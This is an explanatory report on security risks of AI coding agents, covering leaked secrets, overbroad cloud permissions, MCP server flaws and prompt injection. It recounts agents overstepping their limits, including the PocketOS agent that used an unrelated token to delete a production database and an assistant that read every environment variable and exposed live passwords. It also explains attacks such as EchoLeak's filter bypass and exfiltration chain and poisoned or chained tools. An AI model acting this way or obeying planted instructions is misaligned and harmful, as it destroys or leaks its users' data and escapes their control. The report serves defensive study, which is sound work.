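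The monthly figures are more encouraging. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, though the decline seems to have begun earlier.

The annual average is higher than the peak month's 31 per 1,000 (3.1%), so GitGuardian must have calculated the annual and monthly figures differently, and it does not explain how. The claim that Claude Code doubles the leak rate is therefore weaker than it looks, and it was out of date by the end of the same year.

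It is also unclear how much of the gap the agent caused. From April, commits made with Claude Code contained about twice as many lines as others, so each had more chances to include a secret. The agent's users may also have been less experienced, and they decided what to upload. A fair comparison would give similar developers the same tasks with and without an agent.

### What agents do with keys they can read

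The leak rate in commits covers only one place where an agent can put a secret. A coding agent commonly reads a whole project, including the ".env" file. Programmers normally keep that file out of their commits by listing it in an ignore file. But Endor Labs, a security company, points out that an assistant can copy a live token from ".env" into new code. The ignore file does not cover the new code, so the token goes out with the next upload.

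An agent's own records can also contain keys. Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval in a settings file. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that developers had typed passwords into approved commands, and that these passwords ended up in public repositories as part of the settings file. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that Apiiro, the security company that discovered the problem, found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories.

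InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 1,122 secrets in the local settings file and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of projects and saved chats with agents. Anthropic disputed the finding, according to Ganglani's *Claude Code 'Don't Ask Again' Leaked 1,122 Secrets* (2026). The developers typed the passwords and uploaded the files, but someone who clicks "Don't ask again" could easily fail to realise that it saves the whole command. If a stranger used one of these passwords, the case would count as a repeat, since a scan before upload could have caught the file.

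Some people give agents keys on purpose. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* found credentials in such files on GitHub, including payment keys and logins for production databases. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key did not appear in the project's other documentation. Whoever wrote the file had presumably included the key for the agent and forgotten that people could read it too.

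Anything an agent reads can also become part of a prompt, the text its software sends to a language model, which often runs on another company's computers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested what happens to secrets sent this way. Between July and November 2026, its researchers planted unique decoy credentials and web addresses in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services. Strangers then used some of the decoy AWS keys, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

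Intruders had broken into at least three companies that run models for customers. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some middlemen also read prompts and passed them on, even when the sender had asked for no data to be kept. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, then removed three providers from its platform. The test shows that a key can be stolen without appearing in a public file. It does not show that most prompts leak, because the two million is the number of prompts sent, not the number stolen.

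*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which an AI coding assistant collected secrets it did not need during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. It reported that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, so it is weak evidence by itself, and a log of the commands would be better.

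A person with the same problem might have asked a colleague where the file was, or looked up the one missing setting. Reading everything was quicker for the agent, and the repetition suggests that one correction would not have been enough. Udinmwen's article describes agents as lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. An agent doesn't remember its last session, so a correction carries over only if its software saves a note and the agent follows it.

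This case repeats a familiar cloud failure, except that the agent exposed the production passwords itself, with no outsider involved. The agent was only reviewing code but could reach the passwords, which is an ordinary configuration error. Keeping them in a separate store with narrow access would have prevented the exposure.

Agents can also use the keys they find. GitGuardian warns that a coding agent may use a powerful old token that a person would probably recognise as unrelated to the task. Kaplan recounts this happening at the software company PocketOS, where an agent hit a credential error and took a token from an unrelated file.

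GitGuardian analysed the data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian also found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines. Most of the machines were automated build machines rather than personal computers, but coding agents run on both.

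Agents are good at searching, and thieves have used them to find credentials. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack through Nx, a tool for building software, in which malicious versions of Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools already installed on those machines to look for secrets.

### Which cloud remedies carry over

Scanning public code for keys works equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but finding a leaked key doesn't ensure that anyone revokes it. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million email alerts to people who had leaked secrets in 2025, yet its retests show that most old keys stay valid. Scanners now also need to search agents' settings, instruction files and saved conversations, but they cannot search the logs of an outside company that processed a prompt.

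Blocking keys at upload is stronger, because it can stop a leak before a thief sees the key. GitHub's push protection checks each upload for known types of key. GitGuardian thinks push protection helps explain why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable while the total has risen. It suits agents because it does not depend on their judgement. But it is less reliable for keys from new AI companies, whose formats it may not yet recognise, and it does not stop keys from being leaked in prompts.

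Short-lived tokens limit the damage wherever they leak. A token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it on GitHub a month later, and nobody has to remember to revoke it. Short-lived tokens help less against the thieves in hrbrmstr's test, who needed only ten seconds, or against an agent that misuses a token while it is still valid. Adoption is also a problem. Ganesan notes that systems that issue temporary credentials to cloud programs are poorly suited to developers' laptops, and about half of the MCP servers in the analysis he cites still relied on static keys.

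The most direct solution is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files it needs. Another is to store the key in a proxy, a separate program that the agent sends its requests through. The proxy adds the key to each request without showing it to the model. The assistant in the November case could then have read every environment variable without finding a production password.

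*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends sandboxes together with "deterministic hooks", which are fixed checks that run when an agent tries to act. A hook could refuse any command that prints all the environment variables. It would apply in every session, whereas a written warning depends on the model following it. But Ganesan warns that safeguards running inside the agent's own software can fail when hostile content takes control of the agent, so a check is safer if the agent cannot switch it off.

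Decoy keys are a useful addition. hrbrmstr's decoys cost almost nothing and raised an alarm as soon as a thief tried one. They would presumably also catch an agent that picks up and tries a stray key, since an agent can't tell a decoy from a real credential either.

Ganesan argues that no existing method solves the whole problem, and proposes one in which each key stays in secure hardware and works for only one service. A person would approve in advance what the agent may do, and confirm each risky action individually. Nobody has built the full system yet. Even with perfectly protected keys, an agent could do damage through a service it has permission to use, and how much would depend on what the key allows.

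## Permissions wider than the task

Most keys and roles allow far more than their holders use. Cloud customers had this problem for years before anyone gave an AI agent a key. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026, updated in November) argues that agents are amplifying familiar cloud risks like this one more than they are creating new ones.

### Why roles grow

An engineer who sets up a new program in the cloud seldom knows exactly which permissions it will need. If its role grants too few, the program fails at once, somebody complains, and the engineer fixes the role within hours. A role that grants too many causes no complaints and adds nothing to the bill, so the engineer moves on.

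Roles get even broader when engineers are in a hurry. According to Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, engineers copy a role that is already too broad because that is faster than writing a new one, and they rarely trim it afterwards. Stella (2019), in *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach*, adds that people commonly "borrow" roles. A machine can then end up with permissions chosen for a different job.

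Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms and classed nearly half of them as high-risk. An engineer who can't tell which few a program needs will be tempted to give it a ready-made role that covers almost everything.

### How much goes unused

Microsoft calls the difference between permissions granted and permissions used the "permissions gap". It assessed more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities (people and programs with their own access) used less than 5% of their permissions. In two-thirds of the organisations, some rented AWS machines could access all of the organisation's storage buckets. A later edition, the *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, puts the share of granted permissions in use at 1%.

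Figures from 2026 suggest that little has changed. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99% had excessive permissions, some of them unused for 60 days or more. That figure doesn't measure the size of the excess. The best recent measurement is in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which found that 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions used 4% of them over 90 days.

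Much of the 96% comes from accounts that nobody used, since in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. People who did use their access left 83% of their permissions unused, which is a better guide to how far an active account's permissions exceed the work. Oso also studied business applications rather than cloud roles, and some unused permissions may be necessary, since the person who restores backups might do it only once a year. All these companies sell products for managing access or security. Even so, their figures would have to be wrong by a very large margin for the typical role to fit its task.

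Oso predicts that agents will cause harm through this dormant access because they inherit their users' permissions and work without pause. Inheriting permissions is a real risk, but Oso calls its comparison of a human team with an agent illustrative and did not observe agents behaving this way. When Wang and colleagues put a hazard within agents' reach, the agents caused harm in a minority of runs.

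### Capital One: a firewall that could read the bank's files

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in S3 buckets that were closed to the public. It also ran a web application firewall, a program that inspects traffic before passing it to a website. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), a misconfiguration let an outsider make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service, the internal address from which a cloud machine fetches its settings and temporary credentials. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

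The metadata service returned credentials for the firewall's role, and that role could list the bank's buckets and read the files in them. A firewall has no obvious need for either. Martini, an FBI agent, states in the sworn *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) that the role did not list buckets in the ordinary course of business. On 22 March 2019 the intruder used the role to list the buckets several times and to copy files. A list saved on 21 April named more than 700 buckets.

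The credentials were temporary, but that gave little protection, because anyone who could still reach the metadata service could presumably fetch a new set when the old one expired.

Krebs on Security (2019) reports that the breach involved nearly 30 GB of data and affected about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. The complaint mentions about 120,000 Social Security numbers, while KUOW's *Seattle tech worker accused of hacking personal data of 100 million* reports 140,000. Both figures are small compared with the number of people affected, probably because the bank had encrypted some of the most sensitive fields or replaced them with substitute values.

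Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger, who emailed the bank's address for security reports on 17 July about what looked like its data on GitHub. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker indicted on federal charges*. By then, the evidence had been in the bank's logs for nearly four months, since the thief first copied the data.

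The intruder, Paige Thompson, had once worked for Amazon but didn't need inside knowledge. The Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* describes a tool that Thompson built to scan AWS for misconfigured accounts, and reports that more than 30 organisations lost data. Capital One's weaknesses were not unique, though its combination of mistakes may have been unusual.

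Accounts differ on which machine held the role. Stella, a former AWS employee writing three days after the arrest, thought the machine might not have been the firewall and that its role might have been borrowed. A source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security that the firewall held the permissions. The role was too broad on either account. Amazon agreed, in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, that the permissions were "likely broader than intended", though it had an interest in drawing attention away from its metadata service.

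### PocketOS: a domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what the agent did next.

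The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The volume held the production database. In nine seconds, one call deleted the database and the backups that Railway stored with it.

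The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and when Crane wrote the post. Customers were already working again by then, with large gaps in their data, so they were probably not offline for the full period.

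PocketOS did get its data back. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware reported it in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* the same week the loss became news. The data may have come from the off-site copies Railway keeps for emergencies such as a data centre failure. More than 30 hours after the deletion, though, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

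When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a written rule against unrequested destructive commands. The rule is better evidence than the agent's account of its own reasoning, because Crane says the reply matches both Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. Those instructions were in place but did not prevent the deletion.

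People could make the same mistake on Railway. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same call and losing production data. The post does not mention an agent. Railway's staff replied that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but that a deletion made through its programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface only after the PocketOS case.

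### Where the chains could have broken

The two incidents went through similar steps, and at each step there was a control that could have interrupted them.

| Step | Control at Capital One | Control at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong party gets a credential | A firewall or metadata service that refuses relayed requests | A token store that the agent cannot read |
| The credential allows too much | A role without access to customer files | A token that can only manage domains |
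| The damaging request goes through | Buckets that accept requests only from the bank's own network | Approval by a person through a separate channel |
| The damage continues or becomes permanent | An alert when the firewall's role lists buckets | Delayed deletion, or backups stored elsewhere |

Most of these controls would have prevented or undone the harm on their own. The alert at Capital One is an exception, since the intruder listed the buckets and copied files on the same day, but it could have cut the delay in detection from four months to hours. The network restriction would have worked because, according to Martini, the commands came through anonymity services rather than from the bank's machines.

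A narrower role was available from the start, and Amazon told Krebs on Security that it offered a tool for finding roles with more permissions than they needed. In 2019, Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, complained that AWS had no built-in defence against relayed requests, although Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in each request to its metadata service. AWS added its own defence later.

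Sources disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a customer can narrow a project token to one environment. He also lists a sign-in scheme for outside apps with finer permissions. Railway should know which tokens it offers, but Crane has a point about operations, because the workspace and project tokens limit where a token works and not what it can do there. Managing a live service's domains presumably requires access to production, so a project token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

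The PocketOS case resembles earlier cloud breaches, except that the agent did the damage and no outsider was involved. A token with overly broad permissions, left within the agent's reach, was enough to allow the deletion. Separate backups, a standard cloud precaution, would have made it possible to restore the data.

### The confused deputy

In both cases, a program used valid permissions for a purpose they weren't granted for. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an early version of this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

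Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file in which to save debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the place to save the debugging notes. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

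Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging notes had been correct until the engineers added the extra permission. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and Tymshare, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular file. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and could gain more.

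Hardy's solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

Capital One's firewall was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The intruder could not reach the metadata service, but the firewall's machine could, and the intruder chose where it sent the request. The firewall was a confused deputy only for that step. The intruder then had the role's credentials and used them directly, so the size of the loss depended on how much the role could access.

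The PocketOS agent drew authority from the developer's request, which concerned staging, and from a token it found, which was for managing domains. It combined the two to delete the production volume, which neither was meant to allow. No outsider induced the misuse, so this was not strictly a confused deputy case, but the same remedy would apply. An agent that held a capability for only the staging volume could not have deleted the production volume, unless someone had left a stronger capability in another file.

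### MCP servers that act for any caller

Many MCP servers are in the same position as the compiler. They use their own credentials on behalf of whoever calls them, so the database or online service that receives a request cannot identify the agent or person behind it.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how 6,137 MCP servers decide whether to carry out a request. Some servers do not check at all. Many check once, store the approval and accept later requests from anybody. A smaller number tie the approval to a particular caller and check again when a new one appears. Of these designs, only the last prevents one caller from using another's approval.

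Huang and colleagues wrote a program to tell them apart. It finds the point in a server's code where a tool call turns into an action, follows the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and looks for a check on each path. For servers that store approvals, it also runs some of the tools to test whether a call succeeds under an earlier approval.

The program found missing, stored or reused authorisation in 2,846 of the servers (46.4%). The share was 52% among servers for software developers, which often have tools for running commands. Popular projects had the problem too.

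The figure of nearly half describes the MCP servers' code, not how many of the servers strangers can take over. A server that accepts calls only from its own computer is exposed only to other programs on that computer. Huang and colleagues also did a preliminary check of 87 well-known MCP projects, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. Eight of them (9%) had flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely, which is a better indication of the immediate danger.

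The 46.4% concerns whether a server checks its caller, so it also doesn't measure excess permissions. A missing check and excess permissions make each other worse. Little can go wrong when a server that accepts any caller holds a credential for one public calendar, but if it holds an administrator's credential, every caller is in effect an administrator. The person who installs the server can usually narrow the credential, but adding the missing check often means rewriting the server's code.

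### Surplus tools and generous defaults

Errico and colleagues state that MCP tools often have more "ambient authority" than they need. Ambient authority is permission that applies to everything a program does, without the program having to specify it for each action. The compiler's permission to write anywhere in its directory is an example.

An unneeded tool is like an unused permission, because nobody notices it until something goes wrong. The difference is that the model sees a description of every tool and may choose any of them. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They advise users to be selective about which tools they switch on, but a user who is not an engineer may not recognise a dangerous tool. Dangerous tools are also common, as Padilla's scan found more command-running tools than servers.

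Railway is the best-documented case of a platform whose usual setup granted too much access. Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane writes that the process did not warn users what the token could do. Railway hosts software and does not make agents, but it was trying to attract people who use them, and had advertised its MCP server the day before the deletion.

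The evidence about AI platforms themselves is thinner. Palo Alto Networks' researchers showed that an attacker on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, could exploit the permissions of custom jobs to gain wider access, then use a malicious model to take private data. The attack has no known victims. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with serious excess permissions. That figure alone does not show whether AWS or its customers created those roles.

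Agents are also joining other non-human identities, such as programs and automated services, 52% of which already hold critical excess permissions, according to Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap*. If a company's roles are typical and it gives an agent an existing service's role, there is a roughly even chance that the role has such permissions.

### Narrow permissions for an open-ended task

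Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the task requires. An engineer can work that out for a program that copies the day's sales into a report every night. But an agent asked to find out why a test site is down might need the logs, the settings, the database or the domain records, and nobody can be sure which until it starts looking. Errico and colleagues argue that agents are useful because of this flexibility, so removing it would remove much of the reason to use them.

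The usual remedy in the cloud, which Microsoft recommends, is to monitor which permissions an identity uses and remove the rest. This suits programs that repeat the same tasks, but agents less well, because last month's tasks may be a poor guide to next month's. Also, if an agent uses a permission it didn't need, the logs record it as in use, and whoever reviews the permissions next will probably keep it.

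An ordinary program that lacks a permission usually stops, and an engineer investigates, but an agent often looks for another way to finish the task. Its developers want it to, since most obstacles in ordinary work are harmless. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that did not work. Even if Railway had given the agent a token with only the permissions its task needed, the agent might still have looked for a stronger one. Narrow credentials would have had the same weakness in PixelLeak.

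One proposal is to issue a separate token for each task. Railway's MCP server partly does this. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the agent gets a short-lived token that is never saved to disk. Abdelwahab is too optimistic in claiming that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because the agent at PocketOS got around Railway's safer routes by using an old token to call the API directly. The new server protects a customer only after someone has found and revoked the old tokens.

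Somebody also has to decide what each token allows. Microsoft advises granting high-risk permissions on request, for a limited time and with a person's approval. That works when requests are rare, but an agent that works through dozens of steps could produce so many that people stop reading them. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code presumably exists because constantly approving requests is tiresome.

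Keeping production credentials separate requires much less foresight. Nobody can list everything an agent may need to repair a staging environment, but it clearly does not need the production database. Microsoft was already warning in 2021 against using the same roles for development and production. The separation has to leave the agent no way to reach production, for example by running it on a machine that has never held a production key. This would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, whatever the agent decided to do.

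For agents that have to work in production, Oso recommends a dedicated identity instead of the user's own and read-only access at first, with more permissions added later if the logs support it. Oso would restrict changing, deleting and exporting data before restricting ordinary reading. That order makes sense for preventing a repeat of PocketOS, but it would not have helped Capital One, where the attacker used the role to read data.

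The last approach is to make an agent's actions reversible, since it will sometimes do the wrong thing. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. An agent can type a name, so only a message to a person would be a barrier. Railway's 48-hour delay is simpler, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the mistake or being awake when it happens. But a delay helps only with deletion. Nobody can recall a file after a stranger has copied it, so when an agent can read sensitive data, its permissions still determine how much its owner can lose.

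## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still do harm if it follows the wrong person's instructions. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as a single stream of text. No setting separates the two, so the lessons from cloud security about closing servers, revoking keys and narrowing roles help less here.

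### How planted text becomes an instruction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a simple example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. The user then asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The agent's software adds the emails to the model's input alongside the user's request, and the model chooses its next step based on everything in that input. If it mistakes the hidden instructions for part of the request, it calls the email tool and forwards the messages, using permissions the user granted. The same email can work on every inbox that such an agent reads, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

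Planted text can also appear in a web page, a code comment, a file name or a tool description. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never prompts the model directly.

### EchoLeak

The best-known example is EchoLeak, an attack that Aim Security developed against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions to Copilot. The instructions were worded as if they were meant for the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected text.

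The email takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot about a subject it mentions. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding as an example. Copilot then retrieves the email, follows its instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tries to load the image, the request carries those details to the attacker. Microsoft had limited which sites images could come from, but one of its own services was on the approved list and would pass the request on. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

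Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its importance when they describe it as the first injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

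A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer might find no trace of it on its own network. Again, nobody reported a victim. Attackers of any kind were rare in the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues studied.

### An old flaw without the old fix

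Sources disagree about whether any of this is new. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, says that attacks through the text a model reads have "no direct equivalent in classical software security". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the latest case of a decades-old problem, in which commands and data travel through one channel and an attacker passes off one as the other.

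SQL injection is the closest precedent. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by taking the name a visitor types and inserting it into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command that the database runs. Microsoft saw the resemblance too, describing EchoLeak in its advisory as "AI command injection".

Prompt injection also resembles the server-side request forgery at Capital One. An attacker using EchoLeak could not query Copilot or open the company's files, but could get Copilot to retrieve them. This made Copilot a confused deputy, like the bank's firewall. In EchoLeak's last step, a trusted Microsoft service fetched an address the attacker chose. That step was arguably server-side request forgery literally, and Reddy and Gujral classify it that way.

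The older flaws have dependable fixes, though. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command first and take the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads that text as a command. They can guard against request forgery by listing the only addresses a server may fetch, or by requiring extra information, as Google's metadata service did. In each case a fixed rule separates what the program may do from what a stranger asks it to do.

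David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no place to apply such a rule. A database treats commands and stored values differently, but a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as data and train the model to treat it that way, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. David C concludes that injection may never be fully preventable and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Narisetty and colleagues add that SQL has a grammar that lets a program distinguish commands from values, while an instruction in English can take any form.

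The pattern therefore has several equivalents, contrary to Shen and colleagues, but they are right that the established remedies don't cover it. That gap matters for prediction. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults. He expects a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection. Model developers, however, have no equivalent of the parameterised query to make the default.

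### Containing a model that can be misled

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, its owner has to limit what a misled model can do. David C advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct use of the agent's tools. Under a simple rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give to a stranger.

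Willison asks whether a system has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, although an agent that cannot send data out may still delete files or other data.

The hotel's agent has all three, because it reads guests' emails, looks up bookings and sends replies. Its job requires them, so the hotel can limit them but not remove them. An ordinary program, outside the model, could give the agent only the booking that matches the sender and allow replies only to the address on that booking. A guest who planted instructions in an email could then get only their own details. However, the agent could no longer sort out a double booking, because that involves a second guest's record.

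Injected text counts as a new problem when the agent has only the access its job requires, because there is no configuration error to correct and an access system would approve each step. EchoLeak fits this description, since Copilot was meant to read both emails and files, and customers had no wrong setting to change. A stricter list of approved sites, which is an old web control, might have stopped the image from loading. It would not have stopped a simpler version that Reddy and Gujral describe, in which Copilot's answer contains a link and the employee clicks on it.

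Attacks through hidden instructions repeat the cloud pattern in a changed form when the agent has access it doesn't need. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious file in a public GitHub repository led a developer's assistant to take data from private repositories. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the theft, even if the assistant had followed every instruction in the file.

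### Malicious and altered tools

The model also reads each tool's description, which the author of the MCP server writes. A malicious author can hide instructions there, such as to send a copy of every report to a certain address. The author can also offer a harmless tool, wait for users to approve it and then change what it does, which security researchers call a "rug pull". Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require proof of a server's identity or a check that its contents are unchanged, so users are in effect trusting the server's address.

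In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They ran 2,579 tests with four models, using agents that handled email, documents and cryptocurrency reports. An attack counted as successful only if the log of tool calls or the system's final state showed a leak or an unauthorised action. Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers in 34.5%, and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%.

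Hao and Tan argue that companies should treat tool servers as part of their software supply chain, like the packages of ready-made code that programmers download. Attackers have long published malicious packages or slipped harmful code into new versions of trusted ones, as they did with Nx. Companies respond by keeping a list of approved packages, locking the exact version they use and checking its signature. These defenses also work for an MCP server that a company installs on its own machines.

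It works less well for a server someone else runs, because the operator can change the code without the customer installing anything. A customer can record the tool's description and require fresh approval if it changes, but the tool's behavior may change while the description stays the same. Poisoned descriptions are also harder to scan for than poisoned code, because they are written in ordinary sentences.

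Hao and Tan address this with an inventory that records each tool's description, the inputs it accepts, the data it can reach and the checks on its riskier actions. They used it to find 27 problems in their test servers, and 16 remained after they hardened the servers. The inventory cannot show leaks that arise only when one tool's output reaches another. They could detect those leaks only from logs of running agents.

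Untrusted tools repeat the cloud pattern in a changed form. Connecting to an unvetted server is not enough to cause harm, since someone must also build a malicious tool or alter a good one. In most cases, a list of approved tools, a fixed version or a credential with narrow permissions would have prevented the harm, and cloud customers had all of these controls before agents. This conclusion is least certain for a reputable hosted server that turns malicious after approval. If its credential was already as narrow as the task allowed, no standard control would have stopped it from misusing that access.

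### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

Vetting each tool separately can miss a danger even when every tool's author is honest. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses dangerous commands but checks only the command's text. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file with the first tool, then run the file with the second.

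In another case, a browser server had separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. Together, they could send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The server's maintainers first said a report of this problem was outside their security policy, but changed the upload tool about two weeks later.

Zha and colleagues searched for such chains in 10,121 MCP servers they collected between April and July 2025. Their program examined the code behind each tool, and they used a language model to judge whether one tool could produce something that another would use. Fixed rules then kept only the chains that ran from input an attacker could control to a risky action. The program reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools.

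Those reports are unconfirmed, so the better evidence comes from a sample of 100 servers that the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chains reported in that sample, spread over nine servers. When they tried the last tool in each confirmed chain by itself, none of the 19 produced the harmful effect. Three existing scanners reported no chains on the same servers.

The sample is small, and it produced no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, although those servers account for almost a third of the chain reports in the full collection. The study also left out chains that cross from one server to another. An agent often connects to several servers at once, and whoever connected them may be the only person able to review the combination.

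These chains are also changed repeats, because older controls would have contained them. Running the browser in a sandbox without private files would have left nothing to steal, and keeping saved versions would have made the command tool's deletions reversible.

### How well the defences worked in 2026

AI companies have put most of their effort into training models to ignore planted instructions, and the results have improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

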